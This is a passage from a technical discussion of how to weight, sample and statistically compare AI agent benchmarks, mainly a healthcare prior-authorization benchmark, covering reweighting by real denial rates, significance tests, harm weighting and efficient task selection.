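The last approach is to select tasks that current agents fail. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 403 office tasks whose creators looked for work that strong models could not reliably complete. The suite is for training, and a model learns little from tasks it already does well. After training on 363 of the tasks, an open-weight Qwen model improved from 10.0% to 27.5% on the other 40. It also gained 2.8 to 9.6 points on five outside benchmarks.

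The 10.0% starting score does not measure how often the model fails at ordinary office work. Suppose an agent always handles 800 of 1,000 real cases correctly and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 200 right. It will fail about 100 cases in one run. If a designer builds a benchmark from those 100, the agent will pass about half of them on the next run, although it handles about 90% of all 1,000 cases correctly.

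Choosing tasks because agents fail them can also make a benchmark less varied than it looks. Mehta and colleagues warn that tasks with different tools and subjects may involve mostly the same one or two kinds of failure. A benchmark covering scans, surgery and drugs could still consist largely of cases where the agent overlooks a missing document.

### Reweighting χ-Bench with real decisions

Published statistics are a firmer basis for the weights than a round 90/10 split. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers decisions by 14 large insurers on standard, non-urgent requests in 2025. The Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Massachusetts Health Insurance Prior Authorization Practices* (2026) covers 1.58 million requests to private plans in 2024. The figures for traditional Medicare come from *Prior Authorization and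 Pre-Claim Review Program Stats for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), published by CMS, the federal agency that runs the program.

The table applies each denial share to χ-Bench's pooled pass rates for approvals and denials, before rounding.

| Source of the mix | Share denied | Reweighted UM score |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 29.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | 12% | 29.2% |
| Massachusetts private plans, 2024 | 13.8% | 29.0% |
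| Medicaid managed care (low-income patients), 2025 | 14% | 29.0% |
| Affordable Care Act Marketplace, 2025 | 18% | 28.4% |
| Traditional Medicare, fiscal 2024 | 22.9% | 27.8% |

Every real mix raises the score by 9 to 11 points, and the choice among them matters little. Even the lowest and highest denial shares among individual insurers in KFF's 2025 data, 2% and 25%, give scores only about 3 points apart (30.6% and 27.5%). About 5 points of the increase come from leaving out the pended cases and the one case where coverage is not required. The rest comes from having more approvals than denials.

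These statistics omit pends because they count only final decisions. If an insurer asks for a missing report on Monday and approves the request on Thursday, the statistics show one approval, whereas χ-Bench treats asking for the report as a separate task. KFF's 2024 analysis also leaves out requests that were withdrawn or dismissed. The closest published figure to a pend rate is the share of requests approved after an extended review, but insurers reported it so inconsistently that KFF left it out of the 2025 analysis.

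Suppose, as an invented example, that an insurer pends a quarter of its requests once before deciding them. Every 100 requests then produce 125 pieces of work, 20% of them pends. With a 90/10 split for the final decisions, the agents' score would fall from 29.5% to 24.2%. If the score instead counts whole requests, and a pended request is correct only when the agent gets both the pend and the final decision right, the score would be 22.4%, assuming the two steps are independent.

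The published statistics also count insurers' actual denials, right or wrong, while χ-Bench's denials are correct by design. Medicare Advantage members appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, and the plans fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. Counting every reversed denial as an approval would cut the denial share from 7.7% to 7.0% and raise the reweighted score by a tenth of a point, but nobody knows how many of the other denials were wrong.

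Some denials would be pends under χ-Bench's rules. CMS reports that the most common reason appeals succeed in traditional Medicare is that someone supplies documents missing from the first review. Medicare Advantage plans denied 12% of requests in 2025. If half of those denials should have been pends, the reweighted score would fall from 29.2% to 28.4%.

The real denial shares are also averages, so they depend on the mix of requests they cover. The 22.9% denial share for traditional Medicare covers three groups of services, including hospital procedures that had grown suspiciously fast and equipment that CMS considers overused. CMS runs a similar review of home health care, with 1.85 million completed requests and a 97% approval rate. Including that program would lower Medicare's denial share to about 8%.

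A change in averaging method may also explain part of the apparent rise in Medicare Advantage denials from 7.7% to 12%. KFF weighted every request equally in its 2024 figure but weighted insurers by enrollment in its 2025 figure. In 2024, the insurer Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and denied 4.2% of them, while UnitedHealth Group received 1.0 per member and denied 12.8%. If both had the same number of members, their combined denial rate would be 8.5% when weighted by members and about 6.4% when weighted by requests.

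### Matching more than the ending

Reweighting by ending assumes that χ-Bench's approvals resemble those in an insurer's queue. Two of the nine approval tasks start at a peer-to-peer call, where agents did unusually well. An insurer whose agent never took such calls would have to leave out those two tasks and the two peer-to-peer denials. That lowers the score for the 90/10 mix to 22.1%, cancelling more than half of the gain from reweighting.

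The mix of services also affects the score. Imaging accounted for 32% of the Massachusetts requests and outpatient surgery for 4%, but χ-Bench's UM tasks include four imaging cases and 12 surgical ones. Agents passed 34.7% of attempts at the imaging tasks and 21.6% at the surgical tasks, for a combined pass rate of 24.9%. At the Massachusetts ratio of about eight imaging requests to one surgical request, the combined pass rate would be 33.3%.

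An evaluator can't simply add this increase to the one for approvals and denials, because the imaging tasks may include a large share of the approvals, and both adjustments would then partly count the same effect. Chen and colleagues' published tables don't break the tasks down by both service and ending, and a table that did would have only one or two tasks in most cells.

Reweighting also can't make up for missing cases. Medical equipment accounted for 14% of the Massachusetts requests, and generic and brand-name drugs for another 20%. Neither has its own category among χ-Bench's UM tasks. For an insurer with that caseload, about a third of the work has no clear counterpart in the benchmark, and applying a reweighted score to the whole caseload means assuming that agents do as well on that third as on the rest.

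### What reweighting costs in precision

A reweighted score is less certain because it leans heavily on a few tasks. Suppose that results on different tasks are unrelated and all have the same variance, σ². If the tasks have weights v₁ to vₙ that add up to 1, the variance of the weighted average is σ²(v₁² + … + vₙ²). An ordinary average of m tasks has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size, a measure associated with the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

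effective sample size = 1 / (v₁² + … + vₙ²)

In the 90/10 mix, the nine approvals share 90% of the weight, so each has a weight of 0.1. The ten denials have a weight of 0.01 each, and the other six tasks have none:

1 / (9 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.01²) = 1 / 0.091 = 11

The 25 tasks therefore carry about as much information as 11 equally weighted ones. For an agent that scores about 30% with one attempt per task, the margin of error grows from ±18 points to ±27. Leaving out the peer-to-peer tasks reduces the effective sample size to about nine. An evaluator who matches the benchmark more closely to a particular insurer will have a smaller effective sample.

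Building a representative set from the start avoids this loss, but 25 tasks in a 90/10 mix would include only two or three denials, too few to show whether the agent can deny cases correctly. A set of 25 approvals and 25 denials is a reasonable compromise. When its results are reweighted to 90/10, the overall score is about as precise as one from 30 unweighted tasks, and the set still tests each decision on 25 cases.

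### When the mix decides the ranking

HealthAdminBench has 60 authorization tasks, 60 tasks on appeals and denied claims, and 15 equipment orders. *HealthAdminBench* reports results for seven agents. Two used their vendors' own software for operating a computer, and the other five used the benchmark's standard harness. The last two columns give each agent's average, first with all 135 tasks weighted equally, then with the three types of work weighted equally.

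| Agent | Authorizations | Appeals and denials | Equipment | Tasks weighted equally | Types weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, vendor's software | 38.3% | 25.0% | 73.3% | 36.3% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, vendor's software | 26.7% | 18.3% | 60.0% | 26.7% | 35.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 15.6% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 14.8% | 11.1% |
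| Qwen 3.5 | 16.7% | 5.0% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 5.9% | 7.8% |

Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5, both in the standard harness, did equally well on authorizations. Opus completed ten appeals tasks and Qwen completed three, but Qwen completed five of the 15 equipment orders and Opus completed none. Opus scores higher when every task counts equally, though the two would tie if there were 21 equipment orders and the pass rates stayed the same. Qwen scores much higher when every type of work counts equally. A clinic that mainly contests denied claims would prefer Opus, while an equipment supplier would prefer Qwen.

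Third place is even less stable. Kimi K2.5 ranks third when tasks are weighted equally, Qwen 3.5 when task types are weighted equally, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for an office that handles only authorizations.

The top two places don't depend on the mix of tasks, because Opus 4.6 with its vendor's software has the highest pass rate on all three types of work and GPT-5.4 with its vendor's software has the second highest on all three. A different sample of tasks could still change the order.

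Weighting the three types equally makes each equipment order count four times as much as any other task, which cuts the effective sample size from 135 to 90. It also gives more weight to the tasks with the lightest review. Revenue specialists audited a sample of 40 authorization and appeals tasks, but the designers checked the equipment orders only by repeated testing.

An agent that does better on every type of case is certain to get the higher overall score only if both agents face the same mix of cases. Suppose one vendor's agent passes 35% of approvals and 20% of denials, and a rival's passes 30% and 15%. If approvals make up 30% of the first vendor's test set and 90% of the rival's, the overall scores are 24.5% and 28.5%. The better agent has the lower score, an effect called Simpson's paradox. A buyer comparing results from two vendors' own test sets could easily choose the worse agent.

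### The argument over hard test sets

A benchmark made up of hard cases needs fewer tasks to distinguish between agents. Suppose easy cases make up 90% of an insurer's work. The first agent passes 98% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones, while the second passes 99% and 60%. Their overall success rates are 90.2% and 95.1%, so the second agent makes half as many mistakes. Most of that difference comes from the hard cases, but a representative set of 75 tasks would contain only seven or eight of them. On 75 hard cases, the expected scores would be 20% and 60%, so the second agent would very likely score higher.

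Rare cases can also account for most of the harm. A health plan might handle thousands of requests for routine scans for every disputed cancer treatment, yet wrongly refusing that treatment could do more harm than delaying many scans. A benchmark with the same mix of tasks as real work might contain no such case.

Readers may mistake a score on hard cases for the failure rate in real work. The company behind χ-Bench made this mistake in the title of its launch release, *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows*. The best configuration failed 72% of its attempts, but the benchmark was a deliberate stress test, not a sample of real work.

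The objection is right about the headline score, but it does not justify removing the hard cases. Designers can keep them and publish the pass rate and number of tasks in each stratum, as Chen and colleagues did, so that readers can apply their own weights. Reweighting the UM results raises the pooled score to about 29%, but agents still fail most cases. The agents of May 2026 were therefore poor at these reviews under any plausible mix of approvals and denials. How often they would have failed in a real office is unknown, because real approvals may be much simpler than those in χ-Bench.

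A good score on hard cases does not guarantee success on easy ones. Testing agents only on χ-Bench's Hard authorization tasks would not have shown how badly they did on the five Easy ones that need more evidence.

### Weighting by harm

Designers who give hard cases extra weight often do so because they expect failures on them to be costly, but difficulty and harm are different things. A request with 12 criteria may concern a minor operation, and a simple one may concern a drug that a patient needs tomorrow. A more direct method is to weight each kind of case by how common it is and how much harm a failure does:

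weight of stratum s = f(s) × h(s) / (sum of f × h over all strata)

Here f(s) is the stratum's share of real work, and h(s) is the average harm when an agent fails a case in that stratum. Suppose 95% of an insurer's requests are routine and 5% are urgent, and a failure on an urgent request does 50 times as much harm as a failure on a routine one. The urgent requests then have about 72% of the weight.

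| | Routine passed | Urgent passed | Score by volume | Score by harm | Harm per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 90% | 50% | 88.0% | 61.0% | 1,345 |
| Agent D | 80% | 90% | 80.5% | 87.2% | 440 |

The last column counts a routine failure as one unit of harm. Agent C handles more requests correctly, but Agent D does about a third as much harm. An insurer with enough staff to correct the extra routine errors should choose Agent D.

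Insurers already separate urgent requests from standard ones, so benchmark designers can start with that label. US rules generally treat a request as urgent, or expedited, if the normal waiting time could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. The label is imperfect because the doctor's office applies it first. In CMS's program for outpatient hospital services, reviewers confirmed the urgency of only 22.8% of the 10,658 requests that providers had marked urgent.

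A single weight per case ignores how the agent failed, which a separate penalty for each kind of error would take into account. The harm from a wrong refusal also depends on what happens next. Only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials were appealed in 2024, so designers should not assume that an appeal will correct the mistake. Estimating h(s) therefore requires some idea of which errors agents make on each kind of case and a judgment about how bad those errors are.

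People will disagree about that judgment, but they may not need an exact number. Agents C and D do equal harm when an urgent failure is 4.75 times as bad as a routine one. Anyone who puts the ratio higher than that, whether at ten or at 500, should prefer Agent D.

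## Comparing agents and choosing which tasks to run

A buyer choosing between two agents may be able to estimate the gap between their scores more precisely than either score alone. When both agents attempt the same tasks, neither benefits from an easier set, so part of the uncertainty in each score cancels out in the comparison.

### The tasks that separate two agents

Suppose Agents A and B each attempt the same 75 tasks once. Agent A passes 21 (28%) and Agent B passes 15 (20%). Tasks that both pass or both fail don't affect the gap, so only tasks that one agent passes and the other fails help show which is better. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that passed any of these tasks.

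McNemar's exact test gives the probability that coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the results did. If A alone passed nine tasks and B alone passed three, the calculation is:

p = 2 × (C(12, 0) + C(12, 1) + C(12, 2) + C(12, 3)) / 2¹² = 2 × 299 / 4,096 = 0.146

The factor of 2 allows for equally uneven splits in favor of either agent. Equally good agents would produce a split like this about 15% of the time, so it falls well short of the usual 5% threshold. The same two scores can also come from other splits:

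| Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Neither passes | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 0 | 54 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 | 51 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 45 | 0.31 |

Agent A scores 28% and agent B scores 20% in every row, but the gap is statistically significant only in the first, where B passes no task that A fails. A lead of five tasks cannot be significant, because p is 0.06 even when B passes no task that A fails. On a 75-task benchmark with one attempt per task, the smallest gap that can be significant under this test is therefore six tasks, or 8 percentage points.

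A test that can detect a gap won't necessarily do so. Evaluators usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If d is the share of tasks on which the agents get different results, the smallest difference that N tasks can usually detect is about:

2.8 × √(d / N)

The square root approximates the standard error of the difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. With 75 tasks, the detectable difference is about 13 points if the agents differ on 16% of tasks (second row) and 18 points if they differ on 32% (third row). Detecting a 2-point difference between agents that differ on 16% of tasks would take about 3,100 tasks.

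### The leaders on χ-Bench and DAYJOB

On χ-Bench, each configuration made three attempts per task, so an evaluator would compare the two agents' average pass rates on each task. The standard error of the gap is then:

√((Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)) / N)

Var(A) and Var(B) measure how much each agent's pass rate varies from task to task. Chen and colleagues published enough totals to calculate both. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the agents succeed on the same tasks. Calculating it requires results for each task.

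The published totals for each domain limit how closely two agents' results could match. The table compares the leader, Claude Opus 4.6 (28.0%), with the next three configurations. The smallest possible margin occurs when the two agents' successes overlap as much as those totals allow.

| Configuration | Score | Points behind the leader | Smallest possible 95% margin | Margin if results were unrelated |
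|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 1.8 | ±3.7 | ±12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.4% | 3.6 | ±6.2 | ±11.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 7.1 | ±5.9 | ±11.9 |

Opus 4.6's lead over the other two Claude models is not significant, no matter how many of the same tasks they passed. Its lead over GPT-5.5 could be significant, but only if the two agents passed mostly the same tasks within each domain. Even then, the result would depend on the judge, since regrading by GLM-5.2 cut that lead to less than a point. Chen and colleagues released attempt records that should be enough to calculate the true margins.

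DAYJOB's finance results are harder to analyze because Finley and colleagues give no confidence intervals or task-by-task results in their paper, so even the variances are unknown. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23.9%, GPT-6 Astra 21.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 19.8% on 80 tasks, with five attempts at each.

The 4.1-point gap between first and third would be significant only if the two agents' pass rates on the same task typically differed by less than about 19 points (less than one attempt in five). For the 2.4-point gap between first and second, the limit is about 11 points. The agents could be that similar if both always fail most of the tasks, but the overall scores don't show whether they do. In healthcare, where Opus 5.5 leads by 13.1 points on 50 tasks, the limit is about 47 points, which is much easier to meet.

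### How much of a benchmark a comparison needs

An evaluator with a small budget might run only some of a benchmark's tasks and hope to reach the same conclusion as running them all. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, tested this by replaying finished evaluations. Huang revealed the results a few at a time, in hundreds of random orders, and checked when they led to the same conclusion as the full set.

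For each pair of agents, the main decision rule works as follows:

1. Reveal a fixed share of the tasks.
2. Check that every group of tasks, such as a code repository or a service domain, appears roughly in proportion to its size.
3. Resample the revealed tasks a few hundred times and calculate the first agent's lead each time.
4. Conclude that the first agent is ahead if its lead exceeds a chosen threshold and no more than 5% of the resamples fall at or below that threshold. Conclude that it is not ahead if the evidence is equally strong the other way. Otherwise, leave the comparison unresolved.

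A share of tasks is enough if it meets four targets. The rule may wrongly declare a lead in at most 5% of the cases where the full benchmark shows none, and wrongly deny one in at most 5% of the cases where it shows one. At most 5% of cases may end in a conclusion without proper coverage of the groups, and at most 25% may stay unresolved. The limit on unresolved cases prevents a rule from avoiding errors by deciding only the easy comparisons.

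The table shows the smallest share of tasks that met all four targets, in steps of 5%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Any lead | Lead above 5 points | Lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using everyday apps) | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 278 | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing code) | 496 | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
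| SWE-bench Lite (fixing code) | 300 | 276 | Over 95% | 55% | 35% |

On the coding benchmarks, the main obstacle was unresolved comparisons rather than wrong conclusions. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, the rule met the error targets but left 94% of comparisons unresolved. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% were still unresolved after 95% of the tasks. Many of the agents compared there were nearly tied, with 77 of the 276 pairs finishing within 5 points of each other.

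The coverage rule also increases the share of tasks needed. When each group could fall one task short of its quota, SWE-bench Lite met the targets with 75% of its tasks. But dropping coverage altogether is risky. When Huang ran τ-bench's cheapest tasks first, a quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but the selection never covered the domains properly and missed four of the five leads above 5 points.

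The low percentages still amount to many tasks. AppWorld's 15% is 88 tasks and τ-bench's 25% is 70, so the smallest sufficient subsets are about as large as the whole of χ-Bench. Applying the 15% figure to χ-Bench would leave 11 tasks, which is too few to cover the range of its insurance reviews. Those 25 reviews fall into 15 combinations of starting stage and correct ending, so representing every combination would take at least 15 tasks.

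Huang's targets also measure how closely a partial run agrees with the full benchmark, not how well it predicts agents' performance on new cases. If the full benchmark ranks two agents wrongly because it has too few tasks, a partial run that reproduces the mistake counts as a success.

### When more tasks don't help

Some comparisons are meant to rank models rather than complete configurations. An insurer buying a finished product can treat the model and harness as one unit, but a developer choosing a model to run in its own harness needs a ranking that holds across harnesses.

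χ-Bench tested five models in the same four harnesses, with these overall scores:

| Model | OpenClaw | OpenAI Agents SDK | Hermes | DeepAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 16.9% | 18.7% | 18.7% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.1% | 14.2% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.2% | 15.1% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 4.9% | 15.6% | 16.4% | 9.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 2.2% |

GLM-5.1 comes first and Grok 4.3 last in every harness, but the order of the models between them changes. Qwen 3.6 Max is second in two harnesses, third in DeepAgents and fourth in OpenClaw. It scores 11.5 points lower in OpenClaw than in Hermes, a gap that chance would not easily explain, so someone who tested only in OpenClaw would badly underrate it.

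Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this problem with 30,859 attempts on 22 benchmarks. They used a reliability coefficient from educational testing:

reliability = V(signal) / (V(signal) + V(error))

V(signal) is the variance in the quality that the ranking is supposed to reflect, and V(error) is the variance from everything else that can change the order. A coefficient of 1 means a ranking free of error. For ranking models with T tasks and H harnesses, the error is:

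V(error) = V(model × task) / T + V(model × harness) / H + V(rest) / (T × H)

The first term reflects models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, and the second reflects models working better with particular harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks the first and last terms but doesn't change the second.

Suppose V(signal), V(model × task) and V(model × harness) are each 1 and V(rest) is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, the reliability is 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, while adding two more harnesses would raise it to 0.78.

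Hardy and colleagues estimated reliability separately for each of the nine benchmarks in Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete configurations and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. It was lower for models because an advantage that depends on the harness counts as error when ranking them, while an advantage from a good harness counts as signal when ranking configurations.

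Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind, while keeping the same harnesses, would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also measured how similarly two harnesses rank the same models. The estimate for Online-Mind2Web was 0.151, but its 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.577.

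A benchmark with a reliability of 0.99 for configurations may still be unable to separate the top two, because the coefficient depends on how widely the whole field is spread. If true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, reliability is 0.94, but two agents whose true scores are 2 points apart would still be ranked in the wrong order about 39% of the time. χ-Bench can therefore show that Opus 4.6 is better than Grok 4.3 without showing that Opus 4.6 is better than Sonnet 4.6.

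Hardy and colleagues also considered rankings of general ability across many kinds of agent work. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. A model that happens to suit one benchmark gains less when that benchmark is only a ninth of the test. Running all nine in full cost over $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144, or 83% less, and give a reliability of about 0.71.

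Pooling benchmark results helps only if the buyer wants a general ranking. A combined ranking hides differences such as GPT-5.5's strength in authorizations and weakness in care management, which matter most to a company that needs an agent for only one of these jobs. The benchmarks must also share some models and harnesses for their results to be put on a common scale.

### Dividing tasks among strata

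Other methods try to learn more from a small budget within one benchmark. They were tested mostly on coding, web browsing, research and general assistance. The closest test to regulated work was τ-bench's airline service, and many of its original tasks had known faults. No test used insurance reviews or credit files, so χ-Bench's published results are a better guide to where the savings might disappear.

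Designers who want a precise overall score can put more tasks in the strata where results vary most. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the rule in 1934. With n tasks to divide, stratum s should receive:

n × Wₛσₛ / (W₁σ₁ + … + Wₖσₖ)

W is a stratum's share of the work and σ is the standard deviation of its results. For a task that an agent passes with probability p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is 50% and small when the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails. The table applies the rule to χ-Bench's 25 authorization tasks, assuming the current mix of tasks is the one of interest.

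| Terminal status | Current tasks | Pooled pass rate | σ | Neyman's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted to insurer | 8 | 37.8% | 0.48 | 16 |
| Returned for documents | 12 | 1.6% | 0.13 | 6 |
| More evidence needed | 5 | 2.2% | 0.15 | 3 |

With each stratum weighted back to its original share, the new allocation would cut the variance of the overall score by about 31%. But this reduction depends on agents continuing to fail the repair cases. If a new agent passed half the tasks in every stratum, the variance would be 45% larger than with the original allocation of 8, 12 and 5 tasks. The benchmark would also have only nine repair cases for detecting the agent's improvement.

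The gain nearly disappears when pass rates are moderate. In a 50-task test of insurance reviews with 90% approvals and 10% denials, allocating tasks by χ-Bench's pooled pass rates would give 46 approvals and 4 denials instead of 45 and 5. The variance would fall by less than 1%, but the test would lose one of its five denials.

Huang tested Neyman's rule for comparing agents, using the variation in the difference between their scores instead of the variation in a single agent's score. On SWE-bench Lite, it met the targets for detecting any lead with 75% of the tasks, while the main rule had missed them with 95%. But Huang calculated the variances from the finished results. An evaluator starting a new test would have to estimate them from a pilot or from earlier agents.

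### Running only tasks of middling difficulty

If every agent passes a task, or every agent fails it, the task can't help rank them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) therefore proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. On seven benchmarks, this cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The correlation between rankings on the selected tasks and rankings on the full benchmark averaged 0.93 to 0.95, depending on how Ndzomga separated the agents used to choose the tasks from those being ranked. In τ-bench's airline section, 28 of the 50 tasks were enough for a correlation of about 0.95 or higher.

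These results look much better than Huang's, partly because rank correlation is an easier standard to meet. It can be high when a ranking puts strong agents above weak ones but lists adjacent agents in the wrong order, and buyers are often choosing between adjacent agents.

The method fails when too few tasks fall in the middle range. In the scientific coding benchmark SciCode, only four of 65 tasks did, and the correlation dropped to 0.74. The method also requires five to ten agents to complete the full benchmark first, and about 15 for stable results. A large jump in agents' ability can make the selected tasks obsolete.

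χ-Bench has enough earlier agents but would lose much of its purpose. Its 30 configurations passed 864 of 6,750 attempts, so at most 32 of the 75 tasks can have a pass rate of 30% or more. A single task needs 27 passes out of 90 to reach that rate. Agents had fewer passes than that in total on the 12 authorization tasks returned for documents, on the five that needed more evidence and on the five insurance reviews that should be pended, so the filter would remove all 22. The remaining set might rank agents well on complete requests, but it could not show whether any of them had learned to deal with incomplete ones.

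A score on the selected tasks is also a poor estimate of the full score. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the method that starts with tasks whose past pass rates are closest to 50%. With a fifth of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, the typical error was 12.6 points, compared with 3.3 for a random selection.

### Choosing tasks before any agent has run

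A new benchmark has no past results, so Asgari and colleagues also tested 13 ways to select tasks using only their descriptions. They used finished results from ten benchmarks of 45 to 607 tasks and compared each agent's score on the selected tasks with its score on the full benchmark.

The best method for estimating scores, category partition, sorts tasks by features such as subject, type and length, then takes one from each category in turn. With a fifth of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, its typical error was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. For GPT 5.2 Codex, using fewer tasks cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimate was off by 0.8 points.

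The results were less consistent on benchmarks smaller than χ-Bench. The table shows the typical error, in points, when each method selected a fifth of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks selected | Random selection | Category partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 9 of 45 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| SWE-bench Mini (fixing code) | 10 of 50 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| τ-bench, airline | 10 of 50 | 10.8 | 13.0 |

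A fifth of χ-Bench would be 15 tasks. An error of around 10 points would be larger than the gaps between its top four configurations, and would add to the full benchmark's own uncertainty. Category partition can also be inaccurate on larger benchmarks. On one with 307 programming tasks, its typical error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection.

A developer looking for failures to fix should instead start with the tasks likely to be hardest. Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of each task on several factors, then ran the highest-rated tasks first. On SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks chosen this way typically revealed 53 failures, almost twice as many as 100 random tasks. The ratings for all ten benchmarks cost about $45 and can be reused for any number of agents. But the selected tasks understated agents' success rates, with a typical error of 25.8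 points.

For a benchmark of regulated work, the categories could be the strata its designers already use, such as terminal status and starting stage. Sampling from each stratum would keep denials and pends in the sample without requiring earlier results. An evaluator would still have to weight the strata to match the full set, because taking one task from each overrepresents the small ones.

### Generating variants

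Designers can generate more tasks instead of running fewer. In Zhou and colleagues' network benchmark, a program starts with a working network, introduces a known fault and checks whether the agent has repaired it. The correct end state is known in advance, so nobody has to write an answer key for each problem.

The larger sets separated agents whose confidence intervals had overlapped, and they also revealed a difference in safety. An agent based on GPT-4o looked about as safe as one based on Qwen2.5 on 150 problems with cloud software, but it was noticeably less safe on 2,000.

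Zhou and colleagues calculated their intervals as if the problems were independent, but variants share a source, so the design effect applies. If designers made ten versions of each χ-Bench task and results within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the 750 tasks would carry about as much information as 136 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more variants could not raise this number above 150 unless designers also wrote new base cases.

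An agent can also score highly on new variants of a task by learning only that family of problems and not the wider skill. Zhou and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated planning problems of medium complexity. It then solved new problems of that complexity perfectly but failed on harder ones.

The savings would probably be smaller in regulated work because consistent cases are harder to generate. Changing a patient's sleepiness score is quick, but someone has to check that the doctor's notes, the policy and the correct decision still agree. Two thirds of the candidates for χ-Bench failed its automatic checks. Variants are most useful in regulated work as paired cases, which need only a few versions of each task.

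### Sharing information between strata

A hierarchical model estimates the pass rates for all strata together, so results in one stratum inform the estimates for the others. In a simple version, the estimate for a stratum is:

w × (its own pass rate) + (1 − w) × (the average across strata)

w = V(between) / (V(between) + V(within) / n)

V(between) is the variance in true pass rates across strata, V(within) is the variance of single results inside a stratum, and n is the number of tasks in the stratum. A stratum with few tasks has a small w, so the model moves that stratum's estimate strongly toward the average. This reduces the extreme results that small strata produce by chance.

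Suppose an agent passes 40% of insurance reviews overall but fails all five pends. If V(between) is 0.04 and V(within) is 0.24, w is 0.45 and the estimated pass rate for pends is 22%. With 25 failed pends instead of five, the estimate would be 8%.

The 22% estimate could be seriously misleading. Agents failed nearly all the pends on χ-Bench, so pulling the estimate toward the other strata would hide a real weakness. A better model would include earlier agents' results. Because pends are hard for all of those agents, it would pull a new agent's estimate for pends toward their results on pends. But this model would underrate the first agent to handle pends well until that agent had attempted enough of them.

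Hardy and colleagues used a hierarchical statistical model to combine the nine leaderboard benchmarks, then compared the resulting ranking of AI models with results from four outside benchmarks. The ranking put about 89% of pairs in the same order as the outside results, compared with 73% for a simple average of scores. The evidence for an improvement is weak, because three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven AI models and the 95% interval for the improvement included zero in all four. The order of many neighboring AI models in the final ranking was also almost as likely to be wrong as right.

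That test shared information between benchmarks, not between approvals, denials and pends within one benchmark, so it doesn't show how many tasks an insurer could avoid running. The model also needs data from agents that attempted overlapping kinds of case. If one vendor's agent had attempted only approvals and another's only denials, a hierarchical model would still produce estimates for both agents on every kind of case, but the comparison would rest on the model's assumptions instead of results.
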